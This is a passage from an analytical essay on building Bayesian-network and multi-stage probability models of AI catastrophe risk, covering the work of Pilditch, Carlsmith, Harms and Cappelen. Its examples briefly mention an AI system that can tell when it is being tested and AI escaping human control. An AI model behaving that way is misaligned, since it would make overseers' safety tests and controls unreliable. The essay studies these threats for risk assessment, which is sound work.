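Here the left side is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

Not all causes compete in this way. In one of the Utrecht examples, a suspect with both a motive and an opportunity commits a burglary with probability 80%, and a suspect missing either one never does. Both sides of the inequality are then zero. If the suspect is the burglar, both conditions held, so learning about the motive doesn't change the probability of an opportunity. If the suspect is not the burglar, learning that there was a motive makes an opportunity less likely. Many AI arguments have this form, because they describe a catastrophe that needs several conditions at once.

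### Objections to the link between premise and conclusion

"Unless" is harder to translate. Philosophers call reasoning defeasible if its premises give good support to a conclusion that further information could still overturn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock distinguished two kinds of objection to such reasoning. A rebutting objection gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an undercutting objection gives a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion in this case. If a wall looks red, learning that the room has red lighting undercuts the inference that the wall is red, but it may still be red. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) adds undermining objections, which attack a premise.

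A critic could attack the argument "this system passed a thousand safety tests, so it is safe" in three ways. The critic might show that the test records are wrong (undermining), that the system caused harm after its release (rebutting), or that the system can tell when it is being tested (undercutting). In the last case, the records are correct and the system may well be safe, but the results are no longer good evidence that it is.

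In an argument diagram, an undercutting objection can be an arrow that points at another arrow. Bayesian networks have no such arrows, so the modeller has to turn the objection into a node and express its effect in a probability table. Floris Bex and Silja Renooij, two members of the Utrecht team, had earlier treated every undercutting objection as a case of explaining away. Wieten and colleagues showed that this works for evidential steps but not for causal ones.

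Suppose a witness says that a suspect had a motive, but the witness may have had a reason to lie. Lying is a rival explanation for the testimony, so the arrow runs from "reason to lie" to "testimony". Another argument might be that the suspect had a motive and therefore committed the burglary, unless the suspect had no opportunity. Opportunity affects whether the suspect committed the burglary but doesn't explain the motive, so the arrow runs from "opportunity" to "burglary".

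The modeller also has to choose the numbers carefully. In the team's example table, a witness with no reason to lie reports a motive 80% of the time if there was one and 1% of the time if there was not. For a witness with a reason to lie, the figures are 20% and 30%. If the motive had a probability of 50% before the testimony, a report from the first witness raises it to 99%. A report from the second lowers it to 40%, so the testimony is weak evidence against the motive. A purely undercutting objection would leave the probability at 50%, which requires the second witness's two figures to be equal. The team's rule only requires explaining away, which this table satisfies, so the modeller has to check for equal figures separately.

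Arguments can also differ in ways the graph alone doesn't capture. Wieten and colleagues show that four different arguments can produce the same graph, in which two arrows point to one node. Suppose the nodes are "companies are racing", a second factor, and "a company releases an unsafe system". These illustrative tables all fit that graph.

| Role of the second factor | Neither | Racing only | Second factor only | Both |
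|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient on its own (managers underestimate the danger) | 10% | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Needed alongside racing (regulators are weak) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Reason against release (the public is hostile) | 10% | 70% | 3% | 40% |
| Breaks the link (rivals have agreed on shared tests) | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

A reader who sees only the arrows cannot tell "or", "and", "but" and "unless" apart. Under the team's rule, an exception to a causal step only has to make the conclusion less likely when the cause is present. The hostile public and the agreement on shared tests both do this, but only the agreement removes the effect of racing.

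Another difficulty is that nobody can list every exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some general laws have many exceptions that we have not yet met and may not be able to imagine. The word "normally" covers these exceptions in prose, but in a network they have to be included in the probability. They are one reason why the entry for racing is 70% and not 100%.

If the modeller later gives one of these exceptions its own node, the 70% may have to change. Suppose the 70% already allowed for a 20% chance of an agreement on shared tests, and such an agreement would cut the probability to 10%. The entry for no agreement should then be 85%, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. Leaving it at 70% would count the exception twice.

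### What rules can translate and what needs an expert

The Utrecht team wanted crime analysts to keep using the diagrams they already knew. In their 2021 version, Wieten and colleagues first turn an analyst's diagram into an "information graph", which labels each step as causal or evidential. The translation to a network is then mechanical. Each claim and its negation become one node, the labels determine the directions of the arrows, and exceptions add more arrows. The procedure also derives some constraints on the probability tables, such as where explaining away should occur. A person must still check the network for loops and false claims of independence, and supply all the probabilities.

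The labels can be hard to recover. The team's main example adapts a murder case from the Dutch town of Anjum, drawn as a mind map on a template that the Dutch police use. Plain lines connect two possible motives to the claim that a woman named Marjan killed a man named Leo. The analyst might have inferred the killing from a police report and then looked for motives to explain it. In that case the motives compete, and the team's example table puts the probability of murder at 60% or 50% with one motive and 40% with both. Or the analyst might have learned of the motives from witnesses and inferred the killing from them. The motives would then reinforce each other, and a second example table puts the probability at 20% with either motive alone and 80% with both. The mind map fits both readings, and only the analyst could say for certain which was intended. An essay listing several reasons why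 companies might deploy dangerous AI can be just as ambiguous.

Some reasons are neither causes nor evidence of a cause. Wieten, Bex and colleagues extended their rules to cover definitions and bare correlations in *Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Labeled Arguments*. For example, hammers are generally angular, though being a hammer does not cause an object to be angular. Arguments about AI contain similar steps, such as the one from "this system makes plans and pursues objectives" to "this system is an agent".

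These rules can add arrows that don't represent causes, as one of the team's medical examples shows. A tumour low in the oesophagus tends to consist of cylindrical cells, though neither feature causes the other, and such cells are evidence of frequent acid reflux. The rules add an arrow from the tumour's position to reflux so that a scan showing the position can change the probability of reflux. Anyone who used this arrow to predict the effect of an intervention would get the wrong answer.

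The team tested its rules on part of the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts court convicted of killing a payroll guard in 1920. Joseph Kadane and David Schum had already drawn charts of the evidence and built Bayesian networks from them by hand. The part tested concerns whether Sacco reached for a gun during his arrest because he knew he was guilty. He said he carried the gun to shoot rabbits and for his work as a night watchman. The 2018 and 2021 rules each produced a graph largely identical to the hand-drawn one. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one part of one case and compared only the arrows.

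Wieten and colleagues worked from the same chart in both attempts but drew different arrows, because they interpreted the defence's objection differently. In 2018 they drew arrows from the claim that Sacco intended to use the gun to his innocent explanations. In 2021 they treated those explanations as exceptions to the step from "he meant to draw the gun" to "he meant to use it". This made the explanations rival causes of his intention to draw the gun, so the arrows now ran from the explanations to that claim.

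An expert could catch such choices by reading a prose version of the network. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that lists the separate arguments by which the evidence in a network affects a conclusion and puts them into words. The algorithm had not yet been tried on users, and it needed more efficient methods for networks of more than 100 nodes. The Utrecht team had not yet tested its assumption that experts would find information graphs easier to draw than networks.

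### Pilditch's toy example

Pilditch built a complete network for AI risk by hand for a competition held by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. He introduces it with a small example meant to show why missing nodes cause errors. In the example, AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date. If it is feasible, there is an 80% chance that people build it, and otherwise they cannot. The probability that they build it is therefore 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%.

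He then adds a node for whether people have an incentive to build AGI, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, they now build it with probability 90% given an incentive and 5% without one. The answer becomes

0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.30 × 0.56 = 16.8%.

Pilditch's answer fell because he changed the probability that people build AGI if it is feasible. He had earlier put this at 80%, but his new numbers imply 56%. He concludes instead that leaving out incentives caused an overestimate.

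If Pilditch had kept the 80%, along with the 60% and the 90%, the probability of building AGI without an incentive would have had to be 65%, and the total would have stayed at 24%. In general, a probability that is not conditioned on incentives is already an average over the cases with and without them, so splitting it into parts consistent with that average cannot change it. In his full network, he puts the probabilities of building AGI with and without an incentive at 95% and 50%. With those figures, the toy example gives about 23%, and most of the supposed error disappears.

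The extra node can still be useful. Someone who believes both the 80% and the more detailed numbers has discovered a contradiction and needs to revise something. But the more detailed numbers are not necessarily better. A person might know how often companies build technologies once they become feasible, but have only a vague idea of what companies would do without an incentive. That person should probably keep the 80% and change the 5%.

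### Means, motive and opportunity

The full network has eleven nodes. Pilditch organised it around three questions from murder trials: whether the suspect had the means, a motive and an opportunity. He added the questions of whether the "suspect" would exist at all and whether people would want to build and deploy it. His central values are for the year 2070.

| Node | Parents | Probability that it is true |
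|---|---|---|
| Hardware is sufficient and affordable | None | 65% |
| A workable AGI design exists | None | 65% |
| Users cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | None | 50% |
| The system around the AGI is vulnerable | None | 20% |
| Users do not understand that system | None | 40% |
| Misaligned goals (motive) | Design, users' understanding of the system | With a design, 80% if users do not understand the system and 60% if they do |
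| Ability to escape control (opportunity) | Design, users' understanding of the system | Same as for misaligned goals |
| Enough power for a catastrophe (means) | Design, vulnerability | About 100% if both hold |
| Incentive to build and deploy | Motive, opportunity, means, recognition of danger | 1% to 80% |
| AGI is built | Hardware, design, incentive | With hardware and a design, 95% given an incentive and 50% without |
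| Catastrophe | Motive, opportunity, means, AGI is built, incentive | If the first four hold, 95% given an incentive and 10% without |

Where the table gives no figure for a combination, the probability is zero. The tables have 73 rows, 43 of which are zero for logical reasons. The other 30 require judgement, and 16 of those belong to the incentive node. Pilditch describes those entries as speculative and marks the least-studied numbers in his tables as placeholders for experts to improve.

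He gave each input a range to allow for uncertainty. The 65% for hardware, for instance, has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. For every year, a program drew new inputs from these ranges 10,000 times and recalculated the network. The average probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100, with standard deviations of 1.25 and 4.32 percentage points. If people build AGI, the averages are 5.32% by 2070 and 11.22% by 2100, with standard deviations of 3.42 and 6.86 percentage points.

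The central values give nearly the same answer by hand:

0.65 × 0.65 × 0.472 × 0.20 × 0.395 ≈ 1.6%.

The 0.472 is the probability that a workable design has both misaligned goals and the ability to escape control. The 0.395 is the probability that people build such an AGI and a catastrophe follows, given affordable hardware and a vulnerable system.

Carlsmith gave a single figure of 80% for strong incentives. Pilditch's figure depends on whether people can recognise the danger, because few would want an AGI they knew to be misaligned and uncontrollable. The probability of catastrophe, calculated by hand, is about 2.9% if users cannot recognise the dangerous features and 0.2% if they can. The premise chain does not show how much the result depends on this question.

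Users' failure to understand the system around the AGI makes both misaligned goals and escape from control more likely. Treating the two as independent would barely change the 0.472, lowering it to 0.462.

The missing arrow between affordable hardware and a workable design matters more. Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that AGI-like systems would be both possible and affordable to build. Pilditch assigns 65% to each of the two nodes, drawing on Carlsmith for the design. Without an arrow between them, the probability that both hold falls to 42%. If they always went together, the probability of catastrophe would be about 2.4% instead of 1.6%. This resembles the mistake in the toy example, where a node was added but an old number wasn't updated. The higher figure is within Pilditch's range for 2070, but that range doesn't allow for mistakes in the diagram, because the repeated sampling changed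 only the numbers.

### Feedback loops

Pilditch explains his numbers for five of the nodes by appealing to "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people to the danger. No node represents these warnings, and adding one would be awkward because they are part of the loop between accidents and regulation that Carlsmith described.

Racing forms a loop too, because each developer cuts safety testing when it expects its rival to do so. In his network, Pilditch uses racing only to justify particular probabilities. He gives a 50% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI even without an incentive, partly because competitors may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He also gives a 1% chance of an incentive when people know that an AGI is misaligned and uncontrollable. If fear of a rival raised that to 30%, the total, calculated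 by hand, would rise from 1.6% to 2.1%.

Using AI for safety research creates a third loop. Better systems could speed up research on making their successors safe, and safer successors could then take over more of the research. The same systems could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. If current systems are misaligned, their safety research may be unreliable, which would make it harder to correct the next generation.

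The arrows of a Bayesian network cannot directly represent any of these loops. The Utrecht rules exclude them with the assumption that no two claims are causes of each other. Loops are a problem because the network's formula calculates the probability of each combination of outcomes by multiplying each node's probability given its parents, and in a loop these products may not add up to 1. Suppose each of two developers cuts corners with probability 90% if the other does and 10% if the other does not. The formula then gives 0.81 for both cutting corners, 0.81 for neither and 0.01 for each case in which only one does, for a total of 1.64.

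The usual remedy is to copy the variables for each period and draw arrows only forwards in time, which produces a dynamic Bayesian network. One developer's behaviour this year depends on its rival's behaviour last year. If each developer has a 10% chance of cutting corners in the first year, the figures above imply an 18% chance in the second year and 24% in the third.

Here is a version of the warnings loop, again with invented numbers. In any period, the probability of a serious incident is 30% without strict rules and 10% with them. If there are no strict rules yet, governments adopt them for the next period with probability 60% after an incident and 5% otherwise. Once governments adopt the rules, they keep them.

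| Period | Probability of strict rules | Probability of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 38.4% | 22.3% |

The response to warnings lowers the expected number of incidents over the three periods from 0.90 to 0.78. But the probability of at least one incident falls only from 65.7% to 64.1%, because most of the rules arrive only after an incident. Warnings help much less if the first serious incident might be the catastrophe. A network without time steps could not show this difference.

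Even this version is too simple, because an incident prompts stricter rules but is also evidence that the technology is more dangerous than people thought. To include that evidence, the modeller needs another node for how dangerous the technology is, with arrows to the incidents in every period.

Each new arrow also adds work, because a true-or-false parent doubles the rows in a node's table. Suppose a modeller extended Pilditch's network to five periods, with each node depending on its own previous value as well as its current parents. The first period would need 73 rows and each later one 146. The modeller would have to fill in 219 rows, many of them with zeros, if all the later periods shared the same tables, and 657 if the tables changed each time. Making warnings a parent of the five nodes that Pilditch links to them would add 26 rows to the original network alone, 16 of them for the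 incentive node. An expert would then have to estimate, for example, how strong the incentive to build AGI would be in the 2050s if it was weak in the 2040s, a warning had occurred, and users could recognise misaligned goals but the AGI could not escape control.

The length of each period is also a compromise. Yearly steps from now to 2070 require more than forty copies of every node. Ten-year steps require only a few, but then each developer can respond to its rivals only once a decade.

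Pilditch calculates a separate result for each year but leaves out effects from one year to the next, and he names dynamic networks as a way to add them. He notes that his 5.32% probability of a catastrophe by 2070, given that people have built AGI, is therefore the same whether the AGI has existed for thirty years or was finished the day before.

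## Multiplying the stages of an argument

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage and about a 2% chance overall, since multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. By early 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

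Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. Carlsmith's premise chain, the simplest and most quoted network in the debate about AI risk, has the same form, so the criticism applies to it too.

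### The charge and the replies

The most basic error is to multiply probabilities that were estimated without assuming that the earlier stages had happened. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later contests by what he believed about Trump in August 2015, instead of imagining a Trump who had already won the early ones. People who know to condition on the earlier stages may still adjust their estimates too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than experiencing it. They may also forget that an event can happen by a route that skips a stage, though Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

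His last complaint is that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%. If an event has a 50% chance and all its stages are equally likely, each stage needs a probability of 89% if there are six stages, 94% if there are twelve and 97% if there are twenty-four. Someone who never goes above 90% can give a six-stage event at most 53% and a twenty-four-stage event at most 8%. Being cautious about each stage can therefore lead to extreme confidence that the event won't happen, and a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by listing more stages. Yudkowsky points out that the market's 74% implied something like 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without the market.

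The multiplication is exact. If the answer is wrong, at least one input is wrong, or the person wanted the probability of something other than all the stages happening.

Jeff Kaufman replied in this way after Yudkowsky singled out his work as an especially bad case. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He said that his probabilities were already conditional, that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. This is only a recollection, but Yudkowsky's evidence is also thin, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky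 accepted that a low initial probability for Trump might have been reasonable.

Another reader explained why it is hard to condition properly even when one tries to. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to develop the technology for reviving people. Kaufman had about thirty probabilities, and the reader doubted that he could have adjusted each one for every such explanation.

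### A hidden factor

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a catastrophe requires three stages, and there is a 50% chance that competition between AI developers is intense. Each stage has a probability of 80% if competition is intense and 20% if it is not. Once we know how intense the competition is, the stages are independent.

| | One particular stage happens | All three happen | At least one happens |
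|---|---|---|---|
| Intense competition | 80% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| Weak competition | 20% | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Correct overall probability | 50% | 26% | 74% |
| Result if the stages were independent | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

An expert who considers each stage separately will correctly put each at 50%. Multiplying those figures gives 12.5%, less than half the correct answer of about 26%. The correct calculation is 0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76, because each stage that happens is evidence of intense competition, which makes the next stage more likely. An expert who recognizes this but raises the second and third figures only half as much as they should gets 19%.

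If instead any one of the three events is enough to cause catastrophe, treating them as independent gives a probability of 87.5%, when the correct figure is 74%. The independence assumption, which made the sequence of stages look too unlikely, makes catastrophe look too likely here. Adding the three probabilities would be even worse, since it gives 150%.

Adding up the probabilities of alternative routes to an outcome can overestimate the total, even if only one of the routes can happen. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a true probability of 1%, and an expert who dislikes very small numbers gives each one 3%. The total is then 30% instead of 10%. People who argue that there are many ways for AI to go wrong rarely add up explicit figures, so this error is harder to spot than the corresponding error in a chain of premises.

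Adding competition to the network as a node, with an arrow to each of the three events, corrects both answers. The expert supplies seven numbers: a 50% probability of intense competition and, for each event, an 80% probability if competition is intense and 20% if it isn't. From these, the network calculates 26% for "all three" and 74% for "at least one". With six events it needs 13 numbers, compared with 63 if every event has arrows to all the later ones. The expert also no longer has to imagine being surprised several times in a row, because the network raises the probability of intense competition from 50% to 80% after one event happens and to 94% after two.

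The same 80% and 20% can be applied to Silver's forecast, with the hidden factor now being whether Trump's support was firm. Each of the six stages still has a 50% chance on its own, but Trump's initial chance of passing all six is 13%, compared with 1.6% if the stages were independent. Once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 64%, which is much closer to the market's 74% than to the 25% that independence would give.

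A disagreement between experts can also act as a hidden factor. Suppose a sceptic is 90% confident in a view of the world on which each of four stages has a 30% chance, and gives 10% to a rival view on which each has a 90% chance. Averaging the two views gives 36% for each stage, and multiplying the four stages gives 1.7%. The right answer is 7.3%, nine-tenths of which comes from the possibility that the rival view is correct. If the first three stages happened, the sceptic should give both the rival view and the fourth stage a 75% chance. It is hard to make this update in imagination, particularly for someone who finds the rival view unconvincing and does not know how its supporters would reason about the next stage.

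A shared cause can also make the product of the stage probabilities too high. If AI systems misbehave often and openly, that is a sign that alignment is hard, but it also makes companies less likely to deploy them. Suppose open misbehaviour has a 50% chance. If it occurs, the probability that alignment is hard is 80% and the probability of careless deployment is 20%; if it does not, the two figures are reversed. Each then has an overall probability of 50%, so multiplying gives 25%, but the probability of both is 16%. A modeller therefore has to work out how the shared cause affects each stage to know whether the product is too high or too low. Adding a node for the shared cause helps only if somebody has thought of that cause.

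### Carlsmith's precautions

Carlsmith discussed this charge in his report. He accepted that people may not update enough on earlier premises, that the answer may depend too much on the number of premises, and that the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. But he said that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Showing that one method has biases does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many steps.

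Carlsmith tried to guard against these biases with the three-premise version in his appendix and with others that ask how likely things are to go well, starting with a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070. All the versions give about the same total, but he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference. He also did not expect the exercise to do much to remove the biases, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give each version to a different group of people, as the experimenters did with their diagrams of why a car might not start.

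Several of his premises seem to share causes. Someone who believes that commercial incentives usually overcome caution should give higher probabilities both to strong incentives to build APS systems (premise 2) and to harmful deployment (premise 4). Someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps has reason to think that alignment will be hard (premise 3) and that people will fail to contain the damage (premise 5).

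Carlsmith made some allowance for this. He wrote that assuming premises 2 and 3 raises the probability of premise 4 "a lot", and that by the time AI has done a trillion dollars of damage "things are looking dire". It is unclear whether he allowed enough. If full conditioning raised premise 4 from 65% to 80% and premise 5 from 40% to 60%, the total would be 9.5% instead of 5.1%. These increases are illustrative, but neither 80% nor 60% looks extreme.

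Routes that skip a premise probably affect his total less than weak updating does, although critics are right that the chain omits them. He made only a small allowance for these routes, and he said he would be much less worried if he learned that any of the premises was false. On that view, most catastrophes of the kind he describes involve all six premises, so the chain leaves out little of the risk.

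Shared causes also affect how uncertain the final probability is. Carlsmith found that drawing each premise's probability at random from a range gave a narrower spread of answers than setting them all low or all high, and he noted that the random draws missed some correlations. When the premises are drawn separately, high values tend to offset low ones, but a person who is too optimistic about one premise may well be too optimistic about the rest.

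### A dispute over five stages

The charge came up again after the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. In a long reply, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the stages as follows.

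| What might prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align it | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other methods that align it | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI alarms people, who shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

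Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had explicitly assumed the failure of the earlier safeguards, and that multiplying too few probabilities is also a mistake. He thought his case differed from Silver's because Trump would very likely get through the remaining stages if he got through the first few, whereas an AI that is misaligned and has caused no alarm might still be unable to kill everyone.

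Harms replied that calling a probability conditional does not make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at the third stage included shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour that developers want. But the third stage matters only if that kind of training has already failed. Harms suggested combining the second and third stages, with a 91% chance that some alignment method works. This leaves the total unchanged but shows how confident in alignment Bentham's Bulldog has to be.

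Suppose the success of each approach depends on a hidden factor, whether alignment is easy. There is a 75% chance that it is, in which case any given approach works 90% of the time. If alignment is hard, any given approach works 10% of the time. Ordinary training then has a 70% chance of success, and so do the other methods when considered separately. But if ordinary training fails, the probability that alignment is easy drops to 25%, and the other methods have only a 30% chance. Using 30% instead of 70% for the third stage raises the chance of catastrophe from 2.6% to 6.0%. Bentham's Bulldog can defend his 70% if he thinks the other methods would work for different reasons than ordinary training would, but he has to say what those reasons are.

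Harms also objected that the stages leave out some routes to disaster. Most AI systems might be aligned while a single hostile one acquires a devastating weapon, or people might gradually lose control without any attack. People might also use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated this last danger at 8%, so the 2.6% was not his estimate of the total risk from AI.

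Harms then used the method he was criticising. For the fourth stage to save humanity, he argued, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and maintain a ban more or less permanently. If each of these steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is 33%, well below the 60% in the table. Each step would have to have a chance of about 90% for the total to reach 60%. Replacing the 60% with 33% raises the chance of catastrophe to 4.4%. Harms's list is open to the same objections as any other list of stages, because a government frightened enough to unite with its rivals would probably also be willing to keep a ban in place.

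A reader of Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that if catastrophe requires many things to happen, survival requires only that one of them does not. That is true of the five stages taken together, but a single safeguard, such as a worldwide ban, can also depend on several things going right. Most arguments about AI risk mix "and" with "or" in this way. A network can represent both in its tables, whereas a single product represents only "and".

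Harms preferred two stages: whether people build superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. This gives fewer opportunities to update too little. But it also combines every disagreement about alignment, oversight and the military strength of AI into the second number, the loss Carlsmith warned about.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyze the whole question of AI risk this way in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tries. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the four probabilities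 of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier ones have failed.

They compare this to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives if any of them lands heads. The order of the tosses prevents double counting. A ban might be in force even if science would have stopped AI without it, but the calculation counts the ban only in cases where science has not stopped AI.

| Chance that each route works, in the order above | Chance of catastrophe |
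|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk must be very confident in at least some of the survival routes. They also consider a pessimist who gives each route a 5% to 25% chance, which they say makes the chance of catastrophe between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since there are four routes and 0.75⁴ is 0.316; five routes would give 24%.

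These results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, and a person could consistently accept both. He asked about power-seeking AI by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as failure to survive.

Their main argument for the new framing is that it shifts some of the burden of proof to the sceptic. A story about how AI destroys humanity sounds speculative, and a sceptic can attack any step of it. Once the question is how humanity survives, the sceptic has to defend a story too. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as a reversal, because most debates start by assuming that humanity survives and then ask what might go wrong. The reversal can change what people think of and what they feel obliged to justify. The arithmetic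 stays the same, because catastrophe still requires several things to all happen, in this case four failures.

Shared causes can therefore make this product too low as well. Cappelen and colleagues point out that some obstacles to alignment are also obstacles to oversight. An AI in conflict with people is harder to align and harder to control, and both tasks depend on fallible people and equipment. Suppose each route had a 50% chance of success on its own, but a hidden factor made that 80% in a favourable world and 20% in an unfavourable one. The chance that all four fail would then be 20.6%, more than three times the 6.25% in the table. Their method uses conditional probabilities, so it allows for this, but someone who fills in 50% four times has probably not worked out what each failure implies about the next route.

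Leaving out a route to survival makes the risk estimate too high, the opposite of the effect of leaving out a route to catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive because well-behaved AI systems keep dangerous ones in check, which does not fit neatly into any of the four stories. A fifth route with a 50% chance of succeeding would halve the 6.25% estimate. Dung concluded that the method gives an upper limit on the risk and suggested combining it with more direct models, which might provide a lower limit.

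In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle and were willing to add the fifth story, but they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. In their comparison, someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a missing babysitter, and the friend is unlikely to stay away for any other reason. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have seen many guests miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. The estimate is also an upper limit on the risk only if the probabilities for the listed ways to survive are right. If people don't lower those probabilities enough after assuming that earlier ways have failed, the estimate could be too low even though some ways to survive are missing.

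### Stages without dates

Carlsmith's chain also leaves out the order of events. It gives the probability that certain events occur by 2070, but catastrophe may depend on whether dangerous AI arrives before or after a solution to alignment. A model can represent this as a race between the two.

Suppose a chain of premises gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a solution would prevent the catastrophe if it came in time. If nothing stops it, the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and the solution is equally likely to come in 2040, 2060 or 2080. A modeller who uses only the middle dates will conclude that the solution arrives five years too late and keep the estimate at 10%. But if the two dates are independent, the solution comes first in four of the nine combinations, so the chance of catastrophe is only 5.6%. By contrast, raising one premise in the original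 chain from 60% to 65% would only increase the estimate from 10% to 10.8%.

This is a reason to spend more effort on a model's structure and less on refining its inputs. More careful estimates of the premises would never have revealed the missing race, because the chain cannot represent it. But structural mistakes do not always have a larger effect than uncertain inputs. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% to 40% when he varied his inputs, a much larger change than adding dates made in this example. Structural mistakes deserve attention mainly because sampling the inputs does not detect them.

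The race model also makes assumptions. It treats the solution as a single event that removes the danger, though progress might come in many partial steps. It also treats the two dates as independent, though another hidden factor, faster AI progress, could bring both forward. Each improvement to the structure adds places where dependence can be missed, and the simpler chain avoids some of these questions by leaving them out.

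### The direction of the bias

Someone whose probabilities are fully consistent gets the same chance of catastrophe in any format, whether they multiply two stages or twenty, and whether the stages lead towards disaster or away from it. The format matters because people make predictable mistakes when they fill it in, and the effect of those mistakes depends on what they are multiplying. The table assumes that the shared causes push all the items in the same direction.

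| What people multiply | Effect of updating too little | Effect of missing alternatives | Effect of adding more items with moderate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of the stages that lead to catastrophe, as Carlsmith did | Risk too low | Risk too low | Lowers the risk |
| Chances that each way to survive fails, as Cappelen and colleagues did | Risk too low | Risk too high | Lowers the risk |
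| Chances of meeting each requirement for survival, as Soares proposed | Risk too high | Risk too high | Raises the risk |

Harms gives an example of the last row. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that seems moderate. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. But surviving the first ninety years would be strong evidence that people had found a stable way to live with the technology, so the chance of surviving the ninety-first should be much higher than 99%.

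All three mistakes lower the answer for a chain like Carlsmith's, which is a reason to expect its product to be too low unless the person supplying the numbers deliberately corrected for them or was too pessimistic about the individual stages. This does not justify multiplying the product by a standard factor, because the size of the error depends on how strongly the stages are related and how well that person has already allowed for it.

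A modeller can measure part of the format's effect by asking one group of experts about the stages that lead to catastrophe and a similar group about the requirements for survival, using the same outcome and deadline for both. If the first group's answers imply a 5% risk and the second group's imply 40%, most of the difference probably comes from the format. The modeller can then ask both groups which single fact would most change several of their answers at once, which should help identify the missing node.

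## Turning words into probabilities

Carlsmith gave a probability for each of his premises. Most people who write about AI risk give few or none, and even Carlsmith's probabilities are only a small part of those a full network needs. The modeller has to get the rest by interpreting the writer's words or asking somebody for an estimate.

### The size of the tables

Each true-or-false parent doubles the rows in a node's table, so n of them make 2ⁿ rows: 16 for four parents and 1,024 for ten. If the node itself is true or false, each row needs one number. For variables with more states, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give a general formula:

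numbers needed = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s − 1),

where s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of states of the parents and s is the number of states of the node itself. If a node and its four parents each have three states instead of two, the count rises from 16 to 162.

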